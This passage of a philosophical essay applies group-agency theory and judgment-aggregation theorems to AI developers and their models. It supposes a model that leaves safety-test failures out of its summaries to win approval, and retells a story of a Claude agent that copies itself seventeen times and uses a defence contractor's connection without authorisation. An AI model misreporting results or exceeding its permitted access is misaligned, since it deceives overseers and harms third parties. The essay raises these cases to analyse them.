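| Expressive | The members believe it, and naming the company is a shorter way to say so | The members' majority views on connected questions can contradict one another, so the company can't simply adopt them |
| Pragmatic | The people with authority to speak for the company believe it | This works for a dictator, but the same contradictions can arise when several people share the authority |
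| Theoretical | The company behaves roughly as if it believed it, which is a helpful simplification | Some groups form and act on attitudes that nobody can assign to their members, so the attitudes are more than a simplification |

Hobbes's view of groups belongs in the second row. List and Pettit call it a "redundant" realism because, on this view, anything we say about a group can be restated in terms of individuals.

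Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate thinks is sometimes only metaphorical, because these collections of people lack the organisation of a real group agent. The AI development ecosystem is more like the bond market than like a company, so Pettit and Moen would probably agree that "the race wants to continue" is a metaphor.

All three of Pettit's replies depend on the claim that a group has to do something about contradictory majorities. Townsend (2013) questions this claim in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. Suppose a television station asks three viewers about its evening schedule. Two want Olympic diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. These views would be contradictory only if one person held them all. Since a different pair of viewers makes up each majority,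 the viewers just disagree with each other. A contradiction would be a failure of the group only if the group were already a single agent, which is what Pettit is trying to establish.

Pettit answers that some groups have to act. A court must find for one side or the other, and a developer must either release a model or hold it back. Each member who wants the group to achieve its purpose therefore has a personal reason to prevent contradictions, even before any group agent exists. Townsend accepts that this may explain the pressure to be consistent, but doubts that it explains how a collection of people can respond to that pressure as one unless they are already an agent. He tentatively suggests that outsiders help create the agent by treating the group as an agent. Customers, courts and regulators treat a developer this way when they hold it to its earlier statements. But when two developers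 make incompatible claims about how dangerous AI is, nobody accuses the industry of contradicting itself, and the ecosystem resembles the three viewers.

### When members misreport what they think

Moen accepts that majorities can contradict one another and that a group may adopt a view most of its members reject, but he denies that this puts the group in control of its own views. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the model has passed its safety tests and the developer can protect it from theft. Three people have to decide. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks only the first does, and Cara thinks only the second does.

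If they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the company releases the model although Ben and Cara oppose it. If they vote directly on the release, they reject it two to one. Pettit and List take such cases to show that the group's own procedure helps form its view. Moen points out that somebody chose the procedure. A chair can put the two conditions to a vote to get the release approved, or ask only about the release to get it rejected.

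If Ben expects a vote on the separate conditions, he can also influence the result by saying that the model failed its safety tests, although he believes it passed. Cara does believe it failed, so the company officially holds that the model failed and doesn't release it, even though two of the three people who formed this view believe it passed. This would puzzle an observer who treated the company as a rational agent with beliefs based on its evidence, but not one who knew what Ben wanted.

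Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, concludes that we can see how individuals gain control of their groups only if we stop treating the groups as agents. List and Pettit have suggested ways to make members prefer to be honest, but Moen doubts these methods would work in practice. In the pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, payments removed the incentive to lie, but companies rarely charge committee members for their votes.

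Moen's case is a convincing warning against taking a company's official beliefs at face value, but it is less convincing as proof that the company has no beliefs. He shows that misreporting is almost always possible, but how often it happens is an empirical question. A developer whose staff mostly report what they think could still be easy to predict as an agent. Official beliefs also affect what people do after the vote. Once the company has recorded that the model failed, engineers will look for the fault and rerun the tests, and Ben's private opinion won't help anyone predict that. Moen could reply that the engineers are acting on their own beliefs about what the committee decided. The dispute would then return to Rupert's question of whether the record is part of the company's mind or only part of each person's situation.

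Rejecting group agency does not have to mean excusing companies for what they do. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen leaves open that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for their actions.

Moen's argument applies to AI models more easily than Searle's or Velasquez's does, because he adopts List and Pettit's definition of an agent, which doesn't restrict agency to human beings. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rely on a model to summarise the test results, and it leaves out a failure because it has learned that favourable summaries win approval. The company then forms a false belief even though all three people vote honestly. None of them wanted the failure left out, so Moen can't explain the omission by a person's strategy. He could call it a fault in a tool, as Velasquez might. But if the model adjusted its summaries to whatever each committee was likely to approve, a goal of its own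 would explain them better than a fault would. Moen's principle would then support counting the model as a real agent inside a company whose agency he regards as fictional.

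## Whether many judgments can become one coherent set

Pettit and Moen accept that a group's majority votes can contradict one another. Pettit thinks that a group which resolves such contradictions has a mind of its own, whereas Moen thinks its members are only settling which of them gets their way. Philosophers and economists have proved which voting rules lead to contradictions and what a group must give up to avoid them. Their results show that some claims on each side are too strong, though they don't end the dispute.

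### A release committee that contradicts itself

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara sit on a developer's release committee. They have to judge whether the safety tests are reliable, whether the model's results are below the danger limit, and whether release is safe. All three agree that release is safe exactly when the tests are reliable and the results are below the limit.

| | The tests are reliable | The results are below the limit | Release is safe |
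| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it holds both that the two conditions for a safe release are met and that release is unsafe. A different pair makes up each majority, as with Townsend's television viewers.

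The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts in 1986. Three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Lawyers call the problem the doctrinal paradox, but Pettit called it the "discursive dilemma" because it can affect any group that has to answer connected questions.

A group can even contradict all its members. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employee-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each condition, so if the group adopts the majority view on each,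 it must conclude that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

Estimates can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who forecast a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. Each expert's total equals their number of workers times their output per worker. The median forecasts are 26 million workers, €106,000 per worker and €2,900 billion in total, but the first two imply a total of €2,756 billion. The averages are inconsistent too. A developer that combined its staff's forecasts of chip numbers, chip prices and total spending by median or average could approve a budget whose total doesn't match the number of chips times their price.

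### The List-Pettit theorem

The committee might hope to avoid the problem by replacing majority voting with another aggregation function, which is any rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group. List and Pettit proved that a large class of such rules fails. They ask for three things from the group's judgments:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
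- **Consistency:** the group never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.

They also set three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
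- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

According to the theorem, no rule can do all this if the group has at least two members and its agenda contains two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

The proof begins by combining anonymity and systematicity. If it makes no difference who accepts a proposition or which proposition it is, the group's verdict can depend only on how many members accept it, so propositions with equal support must receive the same verdict. On the release committee, three propositions each have exactly two supporters: "the tests are reliable", "the results are below the limit" and "release is not safe". The committee must therefore accept all three or none.

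1. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that release is safe.
2. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that release is safe, since it has not accepted the negation. But a safe release implies reliable tests, and the committee has not accepted that the tests are reliable.

A larger committee with an odd number of members has the same problem if half of the additional members accept everything and the other half reject everything. If the committee has an even number of members, they can split equally over whether release is safe, and the committee must then accept either both the claim and its negation or neither.

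The argument applies to majority voting, unanimity, two-thirds majorities and every other rule that counts support in the same way for all propositions. It doesn't show that contradictions are common. If Cara had trusted the tests, a majority would have judged release safe and the committee's answers would have been consistent.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. List and Pettit themselves call it more controversial than the others, and it seems odd to ignore the members' views on the tests when working out the committee's view on release.

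### Dictators and Arrow's theorem

One might also hope to find a good rule by giving some members more votes than others. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, showed that this often doesn't help. They dropped anonymity and replaced systematicity with two other conditions:

- **Independence:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, but the group may use different rules for different propositions.
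- **Unanimity:** the group accepts any proposition that every member accepts.

If the rule must also give complete and consistent results for every combination of judgments, it can only be a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one particular member's judgments. This is true only if the agenda has enough logical connections. Roughly, a chain of inferences must lead from any proposition to any other, where each inference may rely on further propositions from the agenda. A companion theorem needs fewer connections but keeps systematicity. It leaves only dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", in which the group always adopts the opposite of one particular member's judgments.

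Rankings have all the connections that the main theorem needs. Suppose the committee wants to rank three options, with these results:

- Ana prefers releasing the model to delaying it, and delaying it to cancelling it.
- Ben prefers delaying to cancelling, and cancelling to releasing.
- Cara prefers cancelling to releasing, and releasing to delaying.

Majorities then prefer releasing to delaying, delaying to cancelling, and cancelling to releasing. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can produce a consistent ranking from any individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and compare each pair of options using only the members' views on that pair. Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties,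 by treating a ranking as a set of judgments such as "releasing is better than delaying".

Both theorems matter for group agency because an agent needs goals as well as beliefs. List and Pettit's theorem shows how a company's beliefs could be inconsistent, and Arrow's shows the same for its priorities. If a board preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could reverse any choice among them by holding one more vote.

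The dictatorship theorem with independence and unanimity doesn't apply to the release committee's agenda, because the agenda has too few connections between its claims. As a counterexample, the committee could accept each of its three claims if every member accepts it, and otherwise accept the claim's negation. Ana, Ben and Cara would then conclude that the tests are unreliable, the results are not below the limit and release is not safe. This rule can't lead to a contradiction, because everyone accepts that release is safe exactly when everyone accepts both conditions. No member is a dictator under this rule, although any member can veto a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a court's agenda of the same form as an example to which the theorem applies, but the same counterexample works there.

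The drawback of such a rule is its bias. Dietrich and List showed in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (2005) that a rule for this agenda must be a dictatorship if it always gives consistent and complete judgments, respects unanimity, and treats each claim and its negation alike. A committee without a dictator must therefore favour some claims over their negations. That may be reasonable for a release decision, since a developer can assume that a model is dangerous until the evidence convinces everyone otherwise. But the committee would also judge its tests unreliable when two of its three members trust them, and it might waste months replacing them.

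*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the research to claims about what is possible or necessary, such as "this model could help someone build a weapon". It also cites an earlier finding that majority voting gives consistent results under some non-classical logics. The impossibility therefore depends partly on what the group counts as a contradiction.

### Ways for the committee to avoid a contradiction

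The table shows what the release committee would conclude under different procedures, given the same votes.

| Procedure | Tests reliable? | Results below the limit? | Release safe? | Condition it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the two conditions and infer the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
| Vote only on release | No judgment | No judgment | No | Completeness |
| Vote on release, then the tests, and infer the rest | Yes | No | No | Systematicity |
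| Require more than two thirds for any judgment | No judgment | No judgment | No judgment | Completeness |
| Let any member veto a claim | No | No | No | Systematicity |
| Let Ben decide | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |

The premise-based procedure, in the first row, suits a developer whose written policy lists the conditions for a release. The committee can give reasons for its decision, and outsiders can check whether the reasons support it. But the members must first agree which propositions are premises. If a small trial of the model went badly, Ben might argue that the committee has better evidence about whether release is safe than about whether the tests are reliable. He might therefore want the committee to start from the trial and conclude that something is wrong with the tests or the results. Dietrich and List warn in their 2026 paper that in a complex system, such as an economy or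 the climate, there may be no clear way to tell premises from conclusions.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on release and refuses it. It then has a decision but no agreed reasons. If a customer later asks whether the tests are reliable, the committee has no answer. To give reasons that fit its decision, it would have to overrule a majority on one of the two conditions.

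#### Voting in order

A group that follows a sequential priority rule votes on propositions in a fixed order and skips any question that its earlier answers have settled. If the committee votes first on the two conditions, it concludes that release is safe. If it votes first on the tests and release, it has to infer that the results are above the limit. If it votes first on the results and release, it has to infer that the tests are unreliable. These outcomes are the views of Ana, Ben and Cara respectively, so whoever sets the order can choose whose views the committee adopts.

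Often nobody sets the order on purpose. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it discusses other spending in September, those promises limit what it can consistently decide. A developer that approved its tests in spring and a danger limit in summer would be in a similar position when it decided on a release in autumn.

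A group that settles its judgments in a strict order can't reconsider an earlier one when its consequences turn out to be implausible. Townsend describes a more flexible procedure, which Pettit favours, in which members take provisional "straw votes". If the results conflict, the members consider every way to restore consistency and then vote on which judgment to revise. Townsend doubts that people can jointly intend to set up collective reasoning, because each would be agreeing to serve as part of the group's machinery. But people who agree to obey a referee also give up some control over what happens, and they remain agents who do so intentionally. A company's founders could agree on a first procedure in the same way.

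A group can also adopt the consistent set of judgments that differs least from its members' votes. For the release committee, this distance-based method gives a three-way tie, which someone would still need to break. Ana's, Ben's and Cara's views each differ from the members' votes in four places, and rejecting all three claims differs in five.

#### Demanding or finding more agreement

A high enough threshold also prevents contradictions. If there are k propositions, counting each claim and its negation as one, the group accepts a judgment only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. The committee has three propositions, so a judgment needs support from more than two thirds of the members. Fewer than a third then oppose each accepted judgment, so the opponents of three accepted judgments can't include everyone. At least one member therefore accepts all three, and since that member's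 judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

The disadvantage is that the group often reaches no judgment. In the three-person release committee, more than two thirds means all three members, and they don't all agree on any proposition. With ten connected propositions, the threshold rises to more than nine tenths. A developer could treat the lack of a judgment as a refusal to release, which would make the rule cautious. But if the question is whether to withdraw a model that people already use, the lack of a judgment would leave the model running.

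List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a kind of disagreement under which majority voting can still produce consistent judgments. Suppose the members can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If there is an odd number of members, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are consistent if that person's are.

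For example, if Cara rejected all three claims, the committee could line up in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, and the majority would share all of Ben's views. The original committee can't be ordered this way. Cara is alone in her view of the tests, Ben in his view of the results and Ana in her view of release, so all three would need to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends. Discussion might bring the members closer to such an order, but Moen reports that List and Pettit see no good reason to rely on it.

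#### Letting one person decide

If a dictator decides the committee's judgments, they are consistent as long as the dictator's own judgments are. But the committee then no longer uses what its other members know, and its beliefs are one person's beliefs, as in Hobbes's group under one dictator.

List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which someone has the authority to decide only when the members' judgments conflict, and the members can appeal. They think company directors often have this authority implicitly, and that shareholders who object strongly enough can revolt. The director's views would then decide a few hard cases and have no special weight in the rest.

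### Whether coherence gives a group a mind of its own

List and Pettit take the need for such procedures as evidence that some groups are agents in their own right. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. A group that acts on its judgments has to keep them consistent.
2. It can't always do so by adopting the majority view on each question.
3. It must therefore be ready to hold views that most of its members, or even all of them, reject.
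4. An observer can't explain what the group does by looking only at what its members think, and has to treat the group as an agent.

This is partly right, as a second committee shows. Suppose it also votes on the two conditions and infers from them whether release is safe, but Ben and Cara both trust the tests and think the results are above the limit. This committee concludes that release is unsafe. The first concluded that it is safe, even though in both committees Ana thinks release is safe and Ben and Cara think it isn't. The two cases support List and Pettit's claim, in *Group agency and supervenience*, that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition.

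The members' judgments, taken together, can still determine the group's judgments, even though the two don't match question by question. Anyone who knew the committee's procedure and all nine individual answers could calculate what the committee believes. In that case, the group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes and the way they fit together.

Critics argue that this holistic dependence is not enough to support the fourth step. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls List and Pettit's core argument invalid. A group may often believe what few members believe, and its belief about one thing may depend on their attitudes to another, yet its beliefs may still be reducible to facts about the members and predictable from them. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), Flanagan also rejects the inference, which he thinks relies on an unstated premise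 about how members' attitudes determine a group's intentions.

Defenders of group agency can reply that the members' opinions don't fully explain the group's view, because the group's procedure also shapes it. But the procedure consists largely of what people do, so a critic who wants to explain everything in terms of individuals can include those actions along with each person's opinion of the tests.

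#### Who controls the result

Moen adds that a group's judgments might be consistent without the group controlling them. He distinguishes a weak standard of rationality, which requires only consistency, from a strong one, which requires the group itself to control how it forms its attitudes. He thinks group agency would be indispensable only if groups met the strong standard, and that strategic voting shows they don't.

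Dietrich and List's recent work shows how hard it is to prevent strategic voting. They say a member can manipulate a group's judgment on some question if the member disagrees with that judgment and can move it closer to their own view by misreporting something. They prove that, when three or more questions depend on one another, no rule can prevent all such manipulation while meeting these four requirements:

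- It accepts every combination of consistent judgments.
- It always produces consistent judgments.
- It treats all members equally.
- When the group divides between two complete sets of judgments, it doesn't favour either of them.

The veto rule avoids the result by breaking the last requirement. If Ben wants the committee to share his view of each claim, he gains nothing by misreporting his views. But a member who thought release was safe but wanted to stop it for commercial reasons could still lie and veto it. Dietrich and List also point out that people don't always use an opportunity to manipulate. They may not know how the others will vote, or may care about telling the truth.

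#### What the theorems establish

The critics are right about the fourth step, because the ability to depart from members' views is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency in List's minimal sense. A spreadsheet that applied the premise-based procedure to three strangers' answers would also produce consistent judgments that most of them reject, but neither the spreadsheet nor the strangers together would be an agent, because nothing would act on the results in pursuit of a goal. A company whose staff agreed about everything would never need to overrule a majority, yet it could still have goals and adjust its plans as a unit.

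The first step is also too strong if it requires perfect consistency. Flanagan questions the assumption that all agency is rational. Most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other, and two departments of a developer could likewise have inconsistent forecasts for years without harm, as long as no decision depended on both.

But the theorems do support Pettit's reply that "the company believes the model is safe" can't always mean that most of its people believe it. So an outsider who wants to predict a developer's decisions needs to know its procedures as well as what its staff believe, whether or not one calls the developer an agent.

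### What a company has and the ecosystem lacks

The impossibility theorems pose no serious obstacle to treating a developer as an agent, because a developer can give up one of the theorems' conditions. Most large companies probably combine several of the procedures above. A written policy sets which conditions a committee considers, earlier resolutions constrain later ones, and a chief executive or board decides when the results conflict.

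Such procedures help only if they cover the judgments that guide what people do. Suppose the safety committee records that the tests are unreliable, while the sales department tells customers that they are reliable. A voting rule won't remove this contradiction, because it didn't come from a vote. Someone with authority over both groups has to notice it and make one of them change its position.

The AI development ecosystem has no aggregation function of this kind. Nobody combines the judgments of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, their investors and the governments concerned into one set on which they all then act. The theorems don't rule out that the ecosystem is an agent, because they apply to rules for combining judgments, and a system might have goals without using any such rule. They don't support the idea either, because the argument for group autonomy starts from a group that uses a procedure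 to keep its judgments consistent.

An aggregation function arguably need not be formal. Dietrich and List apply the idea to animals that "vote with their feet" when a herd chooses a direction, and the price of chips similarly combines the expectations of many buyers and sellers. But the herd then walks in the chosen direction together, whereas companies respond to a price separately, some by buying chips and others by selling them. A price also covers only one question, so it doesn't amount to a connected set of beliefs about how dangerous AI is, how fast it is advancing and whether to slow down.

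The ecosystem could acquire a function. Townsend says his three television viewers would have a real problem if they bought the station and had to set its schedule. Likewise, if developers and governments created a joint body to approve new models, its members would have to reconcile their judgments about tests, limits and releases, and would need one of the procedures a company uses.

### When the members are copies of one model

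A developer can also run several copies of a model and let them vote. If the copies always gave the same answers, their majority judgments could never conflict. But the group's judgments would be the same as each copy's, so the group would not be an example of a mind that differs from its members' minds.

Copies don't always agree, because they generate answers with some randomness and the developer may give them different information. Suppose three copies replace Ana, Ben and Cara. Each has an 80% chance of accepting each of the two conditions, independently of everything else, and draws the correct conclusion about release. Their majorities conflict only if one copy accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. This happens in about 9.8% of votes. If the chance of accepting each condition rises to 95%, the copies agree more often and their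 majorities conflict in about 1.2% of votes, or about twelve in every thousand.

The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. If the copies differ only in how cautious they are, the more cautious ones accept a claim only when the less cautious ones do too. They can then be arranged in List's line, and an odd number of them will always produce consistent majorities. If they differ because one read the test results and another read a report on the tests' flaws, they may be divided like Ana, Ben and Cara. So a developer that gives each copy different documents to use more information also makes contradictory majorities more likely.

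Agreement between copies is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between independent people. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List extend this to numerical estimates and connected questions. In that ideal case, contradictions disappear in very large groups because the group's judgments approach the truth on every question, and the truth is consistent.

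Copies of one model do not make mistakes independently. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes their shared mistakes to shared training, the influence of the prompt and the way they interact. Suppose that a common flaw misleads every copy in one case out of ten, and that in the other cases each copy independently has a 90% chance of being right. A single copy is then right in 81% of cases and a majority of three in about 87%. Adding more copies can never raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. Dietrich and List prove a general result of this kind, in which larger groups do better but common causes keep their reliability below certainty.

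Shared errors can make voting harmful. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Estornell and Liu proved that a majority of language models with highly correlated errors can systematically lock in a wrong answer. The paper's method therefore uses evidence from the models' debate as well as their final votes. The auditing method merges lines of reasoning that repeat one another and examines where the rest diverge. Both methods aim to find the right answer to a single question, so a developer using them would still need a way to make its answers to several questions fit together.

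Copies also change what it means to treat all members equally. If three copies of a model join Ana and Ben on the committee and always agree with one another, they outvote the two people on every question. The committee's judgments will be consistent, but only because the model is effectively a dictator. Whoever can start more copies can create more votes. Anonymity is hard to object to when every voter is a different person, but a committee that includes models might do better to count all copies of one model as a single member.

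## Whether models are tools, members or separate agents within a company

A committee that gives each copy of a model a vote treats the copies as members. A developer could also treat them as tools that its staff use to reach a decision, or as separate agents whose aims it can't take for granted. Each view gives a different account of what the developer and its models form together.

Suppose a model reads a week of safety test results and reports that nothing in them should delay a release. If the model is an instrument, it serves someone else's purpose, as a microscope does, and the lab and the model together are just the developer with better equipment. If the report left out a serious failure, that would mean either that the instrument was faulty or that someone had used it badly.

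If the model is a member, the company uses its judgment in making decisions, as it would an analyst's, and the model then works towards whatever the company decides, even if the company rejects its advice. In that case, the company and the model together form a group agent, some of whose members aren't human.

If the model is a separate agent, its aims may diverge from the company's, and it might leave out the failure on purpose to win approval. The company and the model then resemble a firm and a contractor, which act as a unit only while their aims coincide or the firm can enforce its own.

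A human employee is both a member of a company and an agent with private goals, so a model could be both too. Predicting what the model will do depends on knowing which goals explain its work. A safety researcher who loses an argument but still completes the remaining tests is acting as a member, while one who falsifies results to stop a release is pursuing a private goal. A model that isn't an agent could still do part of the company's thinking. Navigation software plans a route to a destination the driver chose, and a model might similarly make plans for goals that only the company has.

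### What people make up and what they only cause

List holds that people constitute a group agent but only cause an AI system to be as it is. Because members' attitudes determine the group's, a critic could suspect that the group is nothing more than its members. Defenders of group agency used the impossibility theorems to reply. List admits that he has no such theorem for AI systems but thinks he doesn't need one, because engineers influence a model's attitudes without determining them, so critics don't have the same reason to suspect that the model is nothing more than its engineers.

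Two developers could have staff with exactly the same beliefs and plans, and train models of the same design on the same data, but start training from different random numbers. Because of that difference alone, one model might come to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass and the other as a failure. If each company adopts its model's verdict, one officially believes that a release is safe and the other that it isn't. The companies' attitudes then no longer supervene on those of their human staff.

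The example shows that a description of the people leaves something out, but that could be a machine with no goals. A random hardware error in one company's spreadsheet could have the same effect, and a spreadsheet is neither a member nor an agent. List suggests that a robotic floor cleaner or a pre-programmed factory robot may be best viewed as an advanced tool. Whether a particular model is more than a tool depends on whether it has representations and goals and acts on them.

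The contrast doesn't place models outside the company either, because it concerns how people are related to models, not how models are related to the company. Employees make up a firm even though their parents and teachers caused them to be who they are. A model could similarly be a product of the staff and, alongside them, a part of the organisation. The contrast does rule out the idea that Claude's attitudes are just the attitudes of Anthropic's people in indirect form. This makes it harder to defend the instrument reading by tracing everything a model does to somebody's intention.

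### When models write the code and train their successors

Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI agents working on long tasks make countless decisions that no person thinks of, reviews or approves. People delegate the work so that they don't have to make those decisions.

Those who see models as tools can reply that nobody reviews the choices of a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, yet it isn't considered a colleague. This is a good reply when people can state in advance what a correct result would be. It is weaker when a model decides which fault is worth fixing or which experiment to run next, because the model is then helping to set the standard for its own work.

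If models count as members of a company, using them more changes whose judgments the company relies on. If they supply most of the findings about code, tests and experiments, the company's beliefs depend mainly on the models. Its directors might still choose its goals, but they would rely on the models' account of the world to pursue them.

Models can also shape later models. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, distinguish three ways in which AI can contribute to its own improvement:

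- It can write better code and designs for its successors, including the designs of their chips.
- It can produce data, such as proofs, software tools and written reasoning, that later models learn from or look up.
- It can divide work among specialised systems, which saves resources that a larger group can then use.

They think weak versions of this process are already under way, but don't know whether it will speed up dramatically or die out. For a developer that wants to keep control of its models' aims, the second route is probably the hardest to supervise. Engineers can review a change to the training code, but a model's everyday output may end up in the next model's training data even if nobody intended it to influence that model's aims.

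If models are instruments, using one to help build its successor is like using a lathe to make parts for a better lathe. If models are members, it is more like Anthropic's trustees choosing their own successors. An organisation's goals can drift when its members select the next members, even if nobody rewrites its charter. If models are separate agents, a model might pass on its own aims. But an old model only causes the new one and isn't part of it, so the new model's aims may differ from its predecessor's as well as from the staff's. A developer with good reason to trust its current model would still have to examine the next one.

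### Where a model's own aims would come from

Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, defend the third reading, arguing that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples to broader values. It may learn the wrong lesson, just as a puppy scolded for urinating indoors may learn only to avoid the living room. Developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, which seems to teach them to pursue objectives persistently. System instructions, users' requests and stored memories also influence the model, and no person controls or observes all of these influences.

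This account makes it likely that a model's working aims sometimes differ from what anyone wanted, whether or not the model is conscious, but it doesn't show that those aims are stable. A model that misreads one instruction today and a different one tomorrow is making mistakes without having a rival plan.

Arbel and colleagues recognise that stable aims are hard to locate. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out a cluster of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear which AI decided this, or how many AIs there were. A person's goals stay with one body, but a single conversation with a model can move between chips around the world. Copies of the same model may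 share a goal or work against one another.

"Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with coherent goals of its own. Treating an AI as a member of a company, or as a separate agent within it, requires thick identification. In the sentence "Claude is a member of Anthropic", "Claude" could mean the trained model, all its running copies together, or one copy that exists for an afternoon. Only something that lasts long enough to receive a decision and act on it can function as a member.

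### Companies run entirely by AI

If models can be members, a group agent might need no human members. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean systems more capable than large organisations of people. Drawing on List and Pettit, they suggest that many AI agents could form a fully automated corporation with representations and motivations distinct from those of its parts. People might design such a corporation, or it might emerge as AI services trade with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly claims that less capable systems could form group agents, as people do, and together achieve a "patchwork" general intelligence.

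An automated corporation could be organised very differently from a human one. Human firms need layers of managers partly because one person can absorb only so much information. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. The employees might be copies of the chief executive. But much of a human group's collective intelligence comes from its members knowing different things, and it is unclear how far near-identical models can gain in the same way.

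A group of AI agents can also be intelligent without being an agent itself. Genewein and colleagues discuss automated corporations and economies of AI agents that coordinate through prices and auctions. Such an economy might allocate resources better than any participant could understand and still have no goal, for the same reason that a human market has none. An automated corporation is a better candidate for agency, because it could keep records, adopt plans and settle conflicts between its parts. It would also be a hard case for anyone who thinks that statements about a company's goals are really about its people, because it would have no staff. They would have to say that the corporation's goals belong to the individual models, or that nobody has them.

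Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for companies of this kind, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. To act in its name, an AI would need a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager would hold and could share in part with subordinates. They expect A-corps to develop coherent goals, for these reasons:

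1. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it needs resources, and above all computing power.
2. The A-corp owns these resources, so a manager that gives authority to an AI with different goals may lose them.
3. Managers will therefore share high-level authority only with AIs that have the same goals, and will audit and monitor the rest.
4. A-corps that do this badly will waste their resources and go out of business.
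5. Those that survive will each pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of their senior managers.

The argument is a forecast about institutions that lawmakers would have to create. Its third step assumes that AI managers can tell which other AIs share their goals, something human developers find very difficult. The fourth step relies heavily on competition. Human firms also go bankrupt when they waste resources, yet many survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

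If the forecast came true, an A-corp might not be a group agent in an interesting sense, because its goals would already belong to its members. A company that pursues its top manager's goals resembles Hobbes's group under one dictator. Arbel and colleagues mention another possible outcome, in which an A-corp adopts goals that a large, united group of lower-level AIs already has, because the managers need their labour.

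### Whether ten models can act as one

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on whether groups of models behave as units. Groups of ten AI agents played a guessing game in which each agent proposed a whole number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react to "too high" in the same way, the total drops too far and then swings back, so they need to take different roles.

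Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

Riedl looked for "synergy", which is information that several things provide only in combination. Two coin tosses give a simple example. Neither coin alone reveals whether the two match, but both together do. One of the measures compares the group with its members:

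S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

Here V is the error in the group's total, X is how far one agent's guess is from an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. Other measures tested pairs and trios of agents, and whether individual agents settled into consistent roles.

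| Condition | Synergy across the groups | Trios of agents predict the group's next error | Lasting differences between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | Yes | No | Fewest |
| Personas | Yes | No | More |
| Personas and thinking about others | Yes | Yes | Most |

Riedl concludes that only groups in the third condition worked as stable, integrated, goal-directed units. The result held for several other models, though a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate and a Qwen reasoning model sometimes got stuck deliberating endlessly.

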